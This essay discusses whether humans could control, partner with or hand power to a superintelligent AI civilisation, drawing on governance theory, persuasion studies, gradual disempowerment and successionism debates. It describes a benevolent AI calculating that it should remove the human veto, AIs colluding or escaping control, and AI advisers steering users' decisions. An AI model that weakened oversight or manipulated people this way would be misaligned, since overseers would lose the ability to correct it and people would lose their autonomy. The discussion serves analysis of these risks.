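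If people could control an AI civilisation's power, that power would no longer be arbitrary. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines a favourable case in which a superintelligence tries to do its job, has authority over one limited area, and answers to human institutions that can suspend or dissolve its role. He tests this case against six standards for unelected institutions, such as central banks. He finds that it fails four of them in ways no particular design would fix, though he thinks new kinds of institution might fix two of these failures.

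Constitutional limits have sometimes restrained powerful officials. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months to save the constitution, but not to change it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after about two weeks. Rost thinks such limits worked because the dictator was not much more capable than other Romans and lived among people who could punish him. Four centuries later, Caesar had a loyal army and became dictator for life. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into obeying.

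It might not need to break the rules to gain more power. Rost expects that legislatures would vote to give it more jobs after seeing it do one well. It might also exceed its powers in a pandemic, save many lives and receive approval afterwards. Because areas of policy overlap, an authority over energy could find reasons to regulate housing, farming and travel. People could agree to every step and end up with no important decisions left to make.

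A right to contest decisions helps only if people can understand the decisions and someone can reverse them. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The program's developer kept its method secret, but the court required only that judges be warned of the program's limitations. Rost distinguishes such secrecy, which disclosure could end, from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access. Citizens might still judge an authority by its results, as patients judge a pill. But an AI that understood how those results were measured better than its overseers did could influence the measurements, and some results take decades to appear.

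A right to object can achieve little on its own, as the European Union shows. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review it but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support from the member governments. The Commission needed those governments' agreement, whereas an AI civilisation would not need anyone's.

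Several weak checks can normally protect people better than one strong one. Suppose publicity, questioning by a legislature and the threat of dismissal each fail to stop an abuse one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But they all depend on overseers who can tell when something has gone wrong. If the AI is too far ahead of its overseers for them to tell in one case out of ten, all three checks fail together in that case. Rost thinks a superintelligence would usually be that far ahead.

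Rost also considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail his standards because they come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow their rulers' reasoning. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that human institutions can meet some of the standards, but leaves open whether any superintelligence could. People who care only about results may want different standards.

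### Why a kind AI might remove the veto

An AI that respected people's right to stop it would solve many of these problems. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an AI with a correctly specified benevolent goal has a reason to weaken that right, because, all else equal, a human veto makes the AI less likely to achieve its goal.

An example shows when this reason would be decisive. Suppose an AI proposes plans to improve human welfare. A good plan adds 100 points, and a mistaken one takes away 300. People veto 60% of mistaken plans, but also 5% of good ones. If one plan in ten is mistaken, the average result per plan is

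without a veto: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60;

with a veto: 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 300 = 73.5.

A benevolent AI would then want people to keep the veto. But if the AI improves until only one plan in a hundred is mistaken, the averages are 96 without the veto and about 93 with it, so an AI that cares only about welfare should remove the veto. An AI that wrongly believed it had become this reliable would also remove it.

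An AI that also valued people's control over their own lives might give up three points to let them keep it. It would be a much better AI to live under. But people would have their veto only because the AI wanted them to, much as the slave has his free days only because his master lets him.

### Leaving, and AIs that guard one another

A right to leave puts pressure on rulers even if nobody can overthrow them. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop the departures. The wall closed the last easy route out, and no outside power was willing to fight to keep it open. People who wanted to leave an AI civilisation would need land, energy and medicine that it did not control, as well as protection from being forced back. They might also have to give up the tuberculosis cure. If several AI powers competed for human residents, people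 could move between them, but it is hard to see why powers that needed no human labour would compete.

Several AI systems might instead check one another. Rost thinks a workable plan would need this, because a single authority could fail everywhere at once. If one AI tried to take over a human town, another could defend the town. But the defender would need a reason to act, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely restrained one another. Different developers could build more varied systems, but those systems could still make agreements at people's expense. Even if they did not, people would depend on their protector as a small country depends on a stronger ally.

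People have more direct control while AI systems still need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lines of AI systems that sometimes fail and need humans to restore them. If people favour well-behaved lines when choosing which to restore, good behaviour helps a line survive. This protection weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves or become so numerous that human help makes little difference. People may also leave the careful choosing to others, since everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. An AI civilisation would already have escaped this kind of control, so people would have to use it before one develops.

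### For your own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own benefit. Pettit counts it as domination when whoever interferes acts on their view of your interests and treats your own view as inferior. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI designed to help people flourish may resist what they say they want, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

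John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, discussed a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. People seldom know enough about each other's futures to use the exception often. An AI civilisation might know that a man's business will fail or that his marriage will make him miserable, so it could find reasons to intervene much more often. Mill's rule would still require it to explain the danger whenever there was time, and then let him go ahead.

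A warning from a vastly superior adviser might be almost as effective as pulling him back. The adviser could choose words that would change his mind, and he would walk away from the bridge believing he had decided for himself.

### What AI persuasion can already do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They compared the changes in participants' ratings with those in a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

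| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for another eight hours of training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

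The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner had made false claims.

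These results could matter in a vote. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Suppose 20% of a town's 10,000 voters support giving an AI authority over their water. If every opponent had such a conversation just before the vote and no supporter changed sides, support would rise to 58% with the AI and 39–47% with humans. This is close to the worst case, because in a real campaign opponents would have their own AI, and many voters would not spend a quarter of an hour on the subject.

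Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a trusted friend might do better against an AI than the debaters did.

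### An adviser who can predict the answer

The AIs in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers assigned. A benevolent adviser would choose its own aims and might tell only the truth, but it could still steer people. Suppose a farmer asks one whether to sell her land. It knows thirty facts that bear on the decision, and it can predict that she will sell if it begins with her debts and keep the land if it begins with her grandchildren. If it answers, it has to begin somewhere, and it also knows what she will do if it says nothing. She decides for herself, without being threatened or lied to, but the adviser has largely determined her decision.

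A person's later approval of a decision does not settle whether it was her own, because an AI adviser can influence her approval too. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, defends advisers that would help people become who they aspire to be. He addresses the worry that others could use them to manipulate people by saying that his design, if followed, should rule out outside interference. Someone would have to make sure that it was followed, and perhaps only the adviser itself could check.

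A country's citizens could all lose influence in the same way and still hold elections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but counts them as permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. By that test, the farmer's country could still recover if its citizens had independent sources of information and could switch the advisers off.

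The farmer could protect herself a little by asking for the best case on each side, talking to her neighbours and waiting before she signs. In the experiments, most of the effect of the AI's persuasion faded after a few months. But participants had usually discussed a policy only briefly, while the farmer might talk to her adviser every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

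## Humanity as a dependent junior partner

The farmer might call her adviser a partner, and many people who don't expect to control an AI civilisation hope for at least a partnership with it. Whether that is the right word depends on what the weaker side could do.

### Four marks of partnership

A weaker partner contributes if it supplies something the stronger one wants and can't easily get elsewhere. It has a voice if its views regularly change what the two do. It understands shared decisions if it can follow them well enough to spot mistakes and explain its objections. It is able to leave if it could end the relationship and still live tolerably. A relationship that meets none of these conditions is plain dependence, and few relationships fully meet all four.

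Iceland's alliance with the United States and Britain shows how the marks support each other. Iceland has no army, but it lies in the middle of the North Atlantic, and during the Cold War American forces used its air base at Keflavík to track Soviet submarines. In 1976, during a dispute over fishing, Iceland threatened to leave NATO, and Britain accepted most of its demands despite having a far stronger navy. By 2006 the Americans no longer needed the base and withdrew against the Icelandic government's wishes. Iceland kept its vote in NATO, but threatening to close the base would no longer have given it any leverage.

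People have compared life under advanced AI to several familiar relationships, which score as follows today.

| Weaker side | Contribution | Voice | Understanding | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | Company | Very little | Almost none | Rarely |
| Pensioner | Mostly past work | A vote | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Little at first | Grows with age | Grows with age | On growing up |
| Ward | Sometimes | Weak | Varies | If a court agrees |
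| Small ally | Whatever the larger state needs | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost |

### Pets, pensioners and wards

Butler compared people's future to the life of horses and dogs, but the best-known remark about pets is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as saying that people might be unable to take control back from computers, and would then live only as long as the machines allowed. "If we're lucky," he supposedly added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

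Minsky may never have made the remark about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources of early AI forecasts, reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in Darrach's article and later called another of its quotations "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind the robot, complained that many quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". None of these complaints is specifically about the pets remark, so it could be genuine, but the article is poor evidence for it.

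A loved dog has a comfortable life and medical care that no dog could invent, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. Breeders have also reshaped dogs to suit human taste, giving pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. An AI civilisation that kept people as pets might be fond of them and still reshape them to suit its own taste, even in ways that harmed them.

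Pensioners are in a much better position. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected machines to take over industry and proposed taxing it to support everyone, by gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He thought people could persuade tame superintelligences to look after them for a while, as grown children look after elderly parents. But workers pay for pensions today partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and because pensioners vote. AI systems would never need a human pension, and a vote would protect people only while the machines obeyed the law.

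Wards can contribute a great deal and still lack autonomy. In 2008 a California court put Britney Spears's father in charge of the singer's money and much of her personal life. She went on recording and gave more than 200 concerts in Las Vegas, but had little say in how she lived. She regained control in 2021 because the court, which had power over both her and her father, ended the arrangement. Wards of an AI civilisation would have no such court to appeal to and, unlike children, wouldn't outgrow the relationship.

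The small ally is the most attractive of these models and the hardest to reproduce. An AI civilisation would not need human labour, but people might still offer it land they own, company, or an independent check on its mistakes. If it stopped wanting these things, people would be in Iceland's position after 2006. They could object, but the stronger side would be free to ignore them.

### Life in the Culture

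The fullest picture of people as junior partners is the Culture, an interstellar society that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks described in novels published between 1987 and 2012. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and its Orbitals, the huge artificial worlds where most people live. There is no money, because the Culture can make far more than anyone asks for. People live in perfect health for about 400 years, choose their own appearance, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on demand. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks names one desire that the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself, "the urge not to feel useless". Its people and machines satisfy it by helping or interfering with less advanced civilisations.

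The citizens score well on the ability to leave, since they can settle elsewhere, and part of the Culture breaks away when the majority chooses to fight a war. They also vote. They contribute very little, although the Minds respect a handful of people with unusually reliable judgement. They score worst on understanding, because they can't follow the Minds' thinking and often don't know what the Minds are planning.

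In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds want to bring down a cruel empire whose politics revolve around a complicated game. They manoeuvre a champion player, Gurgeh, into competing there, and he learns their purpose only after he has served it. While away, he stops speaking Marain, an artificial language that the Culture designed to shape thought, and the small machine accompanying him notices his values shifting and keeps watch over them. In *Excession* (1996), one ship reads people's minds without their consent. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but let it carry on. When something dangerous appears in the same novel, a small group of Minds deals with it largely by themselves.

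Some readers conclude from such episodes that the Culture is a dystopia in which people are beloved pets. They also find it suspicious that most citizens choose to die after a few centuries, although the Minds could surely cure boredom if they considered it an illness. But Banks presents death as a custom with many exceptions, and a society that respected its citizens might well trust their judgement that they had lived long enough. The manipulation is harder to explain away. Gurgeh has great freedom in his daily life, but he is an instrument in the one matter where he affects history.

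### Whether a good life needs a leading role

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's Minds give people what they ask for instead of letting them work out how to get it, and that people never grow any cleverer. These objections would hold even if the Minds weren't devious. His main complaint is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. They don't need people, and he writes that "the humans need to be needed". He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch and has no obvious need for the four children fighting beside him.

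Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom as the Culture's citizens, but with no Minds around. Anyone who would prefer this has admitted that the Minds are a drawback. A defender could reply that the wealth is impossible without them, but Yudkowsky answers that this makes them a necessary evil, even if perhaps one worth accepting. He also thinks charity is a weak justification for the citizens' lives, because the Minds could do the work better and one day there may be nobody left to help.

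A commenter on the same essay argues that the citizens do need the Minds, because human societies keep producing people who seize power for their own glory, and something has to stop them. This is a good reason to have a protector, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint, because a protector doesn't give people anything to do.

A more direct defence is that people have never needed to influence where civilisation is heading to live well. A nurse in Porto has almost no such influence, but her life goes well if she has friends, enjoys music, brings up her children kindly and is good at her job. In the Culture she would lose only the job. Similarly, machines have beaten the world's best chess players since 1997, and people play chess more than ever.

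However, chess stayed interesting partly because players banned computers from their tournaments. One of Yudkowsky's remedies is similar: keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field. The comparison also leaves out a change in the nurse's position. She has no great influence now, but people like her can organise and change a government, and her daughter might become a scientist who cures a disease. In the Culture, no human will ever again make an important discovery. Whether that makes a life worse depends on how much people valued the possibility without ever using it, and they would probably disagree with one another about that.

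Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Machines could do people's paid work and also raise children better than parents do, and a drug could give the benefits of exercise without the effort. Many leisure activities would then lose part of their point too. But Bostrom argues that some aims cannot be delegated. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would not achieve her aim. People might also keep promises to each other, honour their dead or continue a tradition, where it matters that they do it themselves. He adds that pleasure, beautiful experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake would survive.

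This convincingly answers the fear that life would be empty, but it is less convincing for someone whose purpose lies outside herself. A doctor who has spent her life trying to cure tuberculosis wants patients to recover. She would welcome the AI's pill, and she could take up golf afterwards, but she could not continue her work by pretending that tuberculosis was still incurable.

The philosopher John Danaher described this loss in moral terms in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). A moral agent acts and takes responsibility, while a moral patient is someone others ought to treat well. People are normally both. Danaher worried that as machines took over more tasks, people would increasingly receive benefits and get less practice at acting for themselves. Losing that practice would affect more than personal satisfaction, because a society of free citizens depends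 on people who are used to making decisions and answering for them. Bostrom's golfer still acts as an agent on the course, but nobody else depends on how well she plays.

### How dependence could grow without an enemy

People can become dependent without anyone attacking or deceiving them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies, cultures and states cannot run without human work and thought. Voting and shopping help keep these systems serving people, but the systems' need for human participation may help more. People tend to overlook this effect because they have never seen a society that didn't need them to participate.

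In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People mostly earn money by making things for other people. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI, and then its managers. It can charge less than its rivals, which then have to switch to AI too or go out of business. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives companies more reason to use AI. Wages fall, households buy less, and companies sell more to other companies run by AI.

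People could go on getting richer for some time. If their incomes grew by 3% a year while the whole economy grew by 30%, they would be 80% better off after 20 years. But the economy would be 190 times larger, so even if they had received all of its income at the start, their share would have fallen to about 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer get what they need. AI companies would also want land and energy, and if their demand raised the prices of both by 3.5% a year, human incomes would buy about 9% less land and energy after 20 years.

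Culture could drift in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to evolution, with ideas and customs spreading as people copy them. Movements that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, which roughly limited the harm they could do. If AI systems could write a movement's messages, pass them on and keep it going, the movement would no longer need healthy human followers. There has already been a small, fairly harmless case of an idea spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

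States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and often give them less say. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI in its police, courts and offices would need people even less. It might have little crime or corruption, and it could keep holding elections. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

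Attempts to repair one of these systems can weaken another. Voters whose wages are falling might demand a basic income. The state would then support its citizens instead of relying on their taxes, which would give it more power over them and less reason to listen to them. AI companies, by then the main taxpayers, would use their money to lobby against limits on AI and to influence what voters watch. Voters might ask the state to control what AI systems tell people, but this would let the state shape what voters believe. In this account, these problems could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

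In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is too smooth, because they include the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the feedback that would slow it down. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and different countries to take different paths. He argues that people's expectations could matter as much as the technology. Just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, people who believe AI is about to take over could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before AI is able to take over.

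He is right that people are unlikely to lose their livelihoods quietly, but resistance might not help. Strikes work only while employers need workers, so people would have to act early, while AI was still benefiting most of them. A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider international coordination essential, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

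### Whether a few people would rule instead

Many critics accept that most people could lose their influence, but expect it to pass to other people rather than to AI systems. If AI systems obey their owners, the profits belong to shareholders, who can spend them as they like. If a company began using its factories for purposes no human wanted, its owners would have every reason to stop it. A politician who promised to feed starving voters instead of building more data centres should win easily. AI systems could end up in charge only if something stopped all these people from acting in their own interest. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group of owners or officials becomes very powerful.

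In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks assumes that people will control every AI because they will own it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AIs act independently because this works better. An owner who insists on checking every decision would lose to one who doesn't. A law requiring human approval might only produce people who sign whatever an AI gives them because they know they will be replaced if they slow things down. People can also lose power without losing their wealth. English landowners were the dominant class when the industrial revolution began, and they lost much of their influence to manufacturers, although most of them stayed comfortable.

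The critics have the better argument as long as AI systems are honest with their owners and hold no property of their own, because some humans would then have the means and motive to step in. This would do little for everyone else. A ruling group that relied on AI for its information and security might also lose control later, for the same reasons the public did, leaving no humans in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies including taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. A delegate could restore some of a person's influence, but she would have to trust it to represent her, and she might understand its negotiations no better than the Culture's citizens understand the Minds. The more wealth people forgo by limiting AI, the more companies and countries gain by evading the limits.

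### What reliance on AI already does

Dependence can also grow in individuals, and researchers have begun to measure it. In The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

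Lost skill is one explanation, but the study was observational, and the clinics did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used the AI in that period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier figure. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too, and that lost skill may account for less than 6 points of the drop.

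Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had help. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those without a chatbot. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster.

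A programmer who doesn't understand her own code can't easily tell when the AI assistant is wrong, and can't do without it. But the hints in the Turkish study show that the loss of understanding depends on how people design and use the AI. An AI civilisation that wanted capable human partners could teach with hints, though a company that wants satisfied customers may prefer its AI to give answers.

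Another study from January 2026, *Who's in Charge?*, examined judgement instead of skill. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for replaced value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. In a typical severe case, a user might ask for a complete message to her partner and send it unchanged.

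A rate of one in 1,300 is low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, which gives developers a commercial reason to tolerate them. Where users had clearly sent such messages or acted on such advice, their ratings were lower, and some expressed regret. The share of conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. An AI classified the cases from the conversations alone, so the figures measure risk rather than how often people's lives changed. Most of the conversations showed no sign of the problem.

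### Growing up, stepping back or merging

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky suggests that people should grow into Minds themselves, slowly enough to enjoy it, and then decide what sort of galaxy they want. This would restore their understanding and perhaps let them contribute again. A commenter points out that among billions of people, someone will want to become a Mind immediately. Everyone else would then be junior to that person. To prevent this, somebody would have to control how fast each person could grow. While the limits lasted, people would still live under a power they couldn't match. People who refused enhancement would end up like the ordinary scientists in Chiang's story, trying to interpret the work of their enhanced neighbours.

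A powerful AI could also rescue people from urgent dangers and then step back. It would cure tuberculosis, because the patients can't wait, but leave people to make their own discoveries in physics. It would be hard to decide where rescue should stop, because a discovery that people would take 200 years to make by themselves might have prevented many deaths in the meantime. Yudkowsky also mentions designing human-level minds that wouldn't be bothered by being overshadowed. For people who already exist, this would mean removing their wish to be needed, which would not make them more autonomous, just as removing a slave's wish for freedom would not make the slave freer.

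In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher considered both enhancement and a life organised around games. He preferred the games, partly because enhanced people might remain tied to competition and work. Others would accept the competition and merge with machines to keep up. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of her brain and simulates it. She can switch between the tissue and the simulation, and when she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. At the end her mind runs entirely on a computer, which can be faster and larger than a brain.

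Whether she has survived depends on what a person is. If she is her memories and character, as followers of John Locke believe, she has probably survived unharmed. If she is a living human animal, she died on the table and a good copy replaced her. Her own report can't settle this, since an accurate simulation would say it felt fine whether or not it felt anything.

Keeping the brain and adding a machine to it may only postpone the problem, though it seems safer. Suppose a woman adds a machine that begins with the same capacity as her brain and doubles in capacity every year. After ten years, her brain does about 0.1% of the thinking. If the machine also works ten thousand times faster, it has to wait for her brain on every joint decision. Competitors without a brain would not have this delay, so she would be under pressure to let the machine decide more and more by itself. Growth on this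 scale need not destroy her, since people change enormously between the ages of eight and eighty and remain themselves. But she would become the junior partner if the machine developed aims that her brain could neither understand nor refuse.

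## Proposals to hand power to AI, and the case against them

Some people want humanity to give up control of the future. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander distinguished two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace humanity as the ruling or surviving intelligence, even at the expense of human interests. Handover means deliberately transferring governing decisions to AI systems in the belief that this serves human interests. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handover plausible.

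The difference matters when human interests conflict with something the AI considers better, such as replacing each person with 63 happy digital minds. A supporter of handover wants the AI to side with people, and a successionist doesn't. But people living under the AI might not know which kind of AI they had, and they could no longer overrule either kind. Alexander's distinction separates the two motives fairly well, but if an AI's makers had misjudged it, a handover would turn into a succession whatever they had intended.

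### AI as humanity's children

Open successionists are rare. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says she has overheard people in San Francisco accept the disappearance of all humans, provided something better took their place, but she doesn't think the view is common. One defender is Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him describing a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". People often kill rodents as pests, so the comparison suggests that such a being might treat humans badly. The same essay quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who compares AI to children, whom parents guide and teach but don't treat as machines to control.

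The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is more than a comparison. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that evolution tends to make creatures wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even different ones. He then argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist later, whether or not DNA transmits the similarity. People also pass on languages, skills and customs, and AI systems are inheriting nearly all the human culture they can absorb.

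Hanson accepts that the definition covers some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble is technically your descendant, but not a valuable one, because it shares so little with you and soon stops. He says the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of your features, need your support, are likely to spread, and do little harm to your other descendants.

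Readers objected that people care about their children because of instinct and tradition, and that calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people care about them in the same way. Hanson's argument also has trouble with his own standards. An AI civilisation that pushed aside everyone's grandchildren would do a great deal of harm to other descendants, and it would be a rival by his definition because it would share the planet with living people. His argument may give people a reason to welcome AIs that leave room for human children, but welcoming such AIs isn't successionism.

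### What an unaligned civilisation might be worth

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked how happy people should be if an unaligned AI took control and achieved its goals. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a future with a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as one with aligned AI. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI in general might make up for only about 25% of the value lost through failed alignment, and thought that further reflection could move this figure to 0% or above 90%.

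Christiano argued that a conscious AI may deserve kindness and still do nothing good with the universe, and he warned against confusing the two questions. He thought comparing AIs to children was no better than comparing them to companies, which people also create, and asked readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in search of profit. Companies will also be able to make AIs that seem so sympathetic that anyone who doubts them looks like a monster.

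He still thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and defended this with a strange thought experiment. In it, people simulate the evolution of an intelligent species, stop shortly before it builds AI, and give it control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to risk extinction by building its own AI. A ruthless civilisation could cheat by taking a new world and keeping its old one, so the simulators would release only a species that would make the same swap itself.

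Christiano called the idea insane and hopelessly impractical. He meant it to show that good successors are possible, and it has little bearing on the systems that companies train today. In practice, he advised building aligned AI if at all possible, because people could then keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything permanent. He treated a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proved too difficult.

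Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, was more sympathetic to unaligned AI. In 2024 he considered it from a utilitarian standpoint. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. It doesn't matter whose preferences come true, only how many beings live well.
2. Unaligned AIs could well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and most theories explain it by how a mind processes information.
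3. AIs that learn from human writing will probably not have goals as arbitrary as making paperclips.
4. People aren't trying to fill the universe with happy beings. They spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and many would rather keep a forest than build a data centre full of contented minds.

He concluded that aligning AI with human preferences might be roughly neutral on this view. The fourth premise makes the comparison look closer than it is, because it assumes future humans will keep their present habits. People with aligned AI could change their minds if utilitarianism turned out to be right, but an unaligned civilisation with worse values might never give anyone that chance.

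Barnett did want alignment for the sake of people alive today, but he was less keen on slowing AI down, because people would die waiting for the cures it might bring. He even thought that AI killing everyone would be not much worse than the same people dying of ageing over several decades. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of humanity, die each year. Even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could therefore accept quite a long delay without giving any weight to future generations.

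### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, who was first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism* to explain why the idea appeals to people, whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the argument that it could destroy humanity. They also want to think of themselves as good, and many are sad that their own talents may soon be obsolete. Believing that humanity's replacement is noble removes all this discomfort, so Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread. He also expects them to draw on ideas people already hold, such as guilt about the environment, opposition to prejudice, and faith in progress.

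Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, gives Barnett as an example. As Kulveit reads him, Barnett thought in 2023 that an AI-dominated future would be very bad and that forecasting and coordination might prevent it, but by 2025 he was calling it inevitable and good. People can change their minds for good reasons, though, and Kulveit admits he missed most of what Barnett wrote in between.

A commenter on the longer essay complained that Kulveit had speculated about his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. The complaint is fair, because a comforting belief may still be true. Kulveit does give some direct arguments in an appendix. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would require force or trickery. Humans could also become much wiser, individually and together, and would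 then be better able to decide whether to step aside. He adds that skill at persuasion isn't moral insight. Some versions of GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights.

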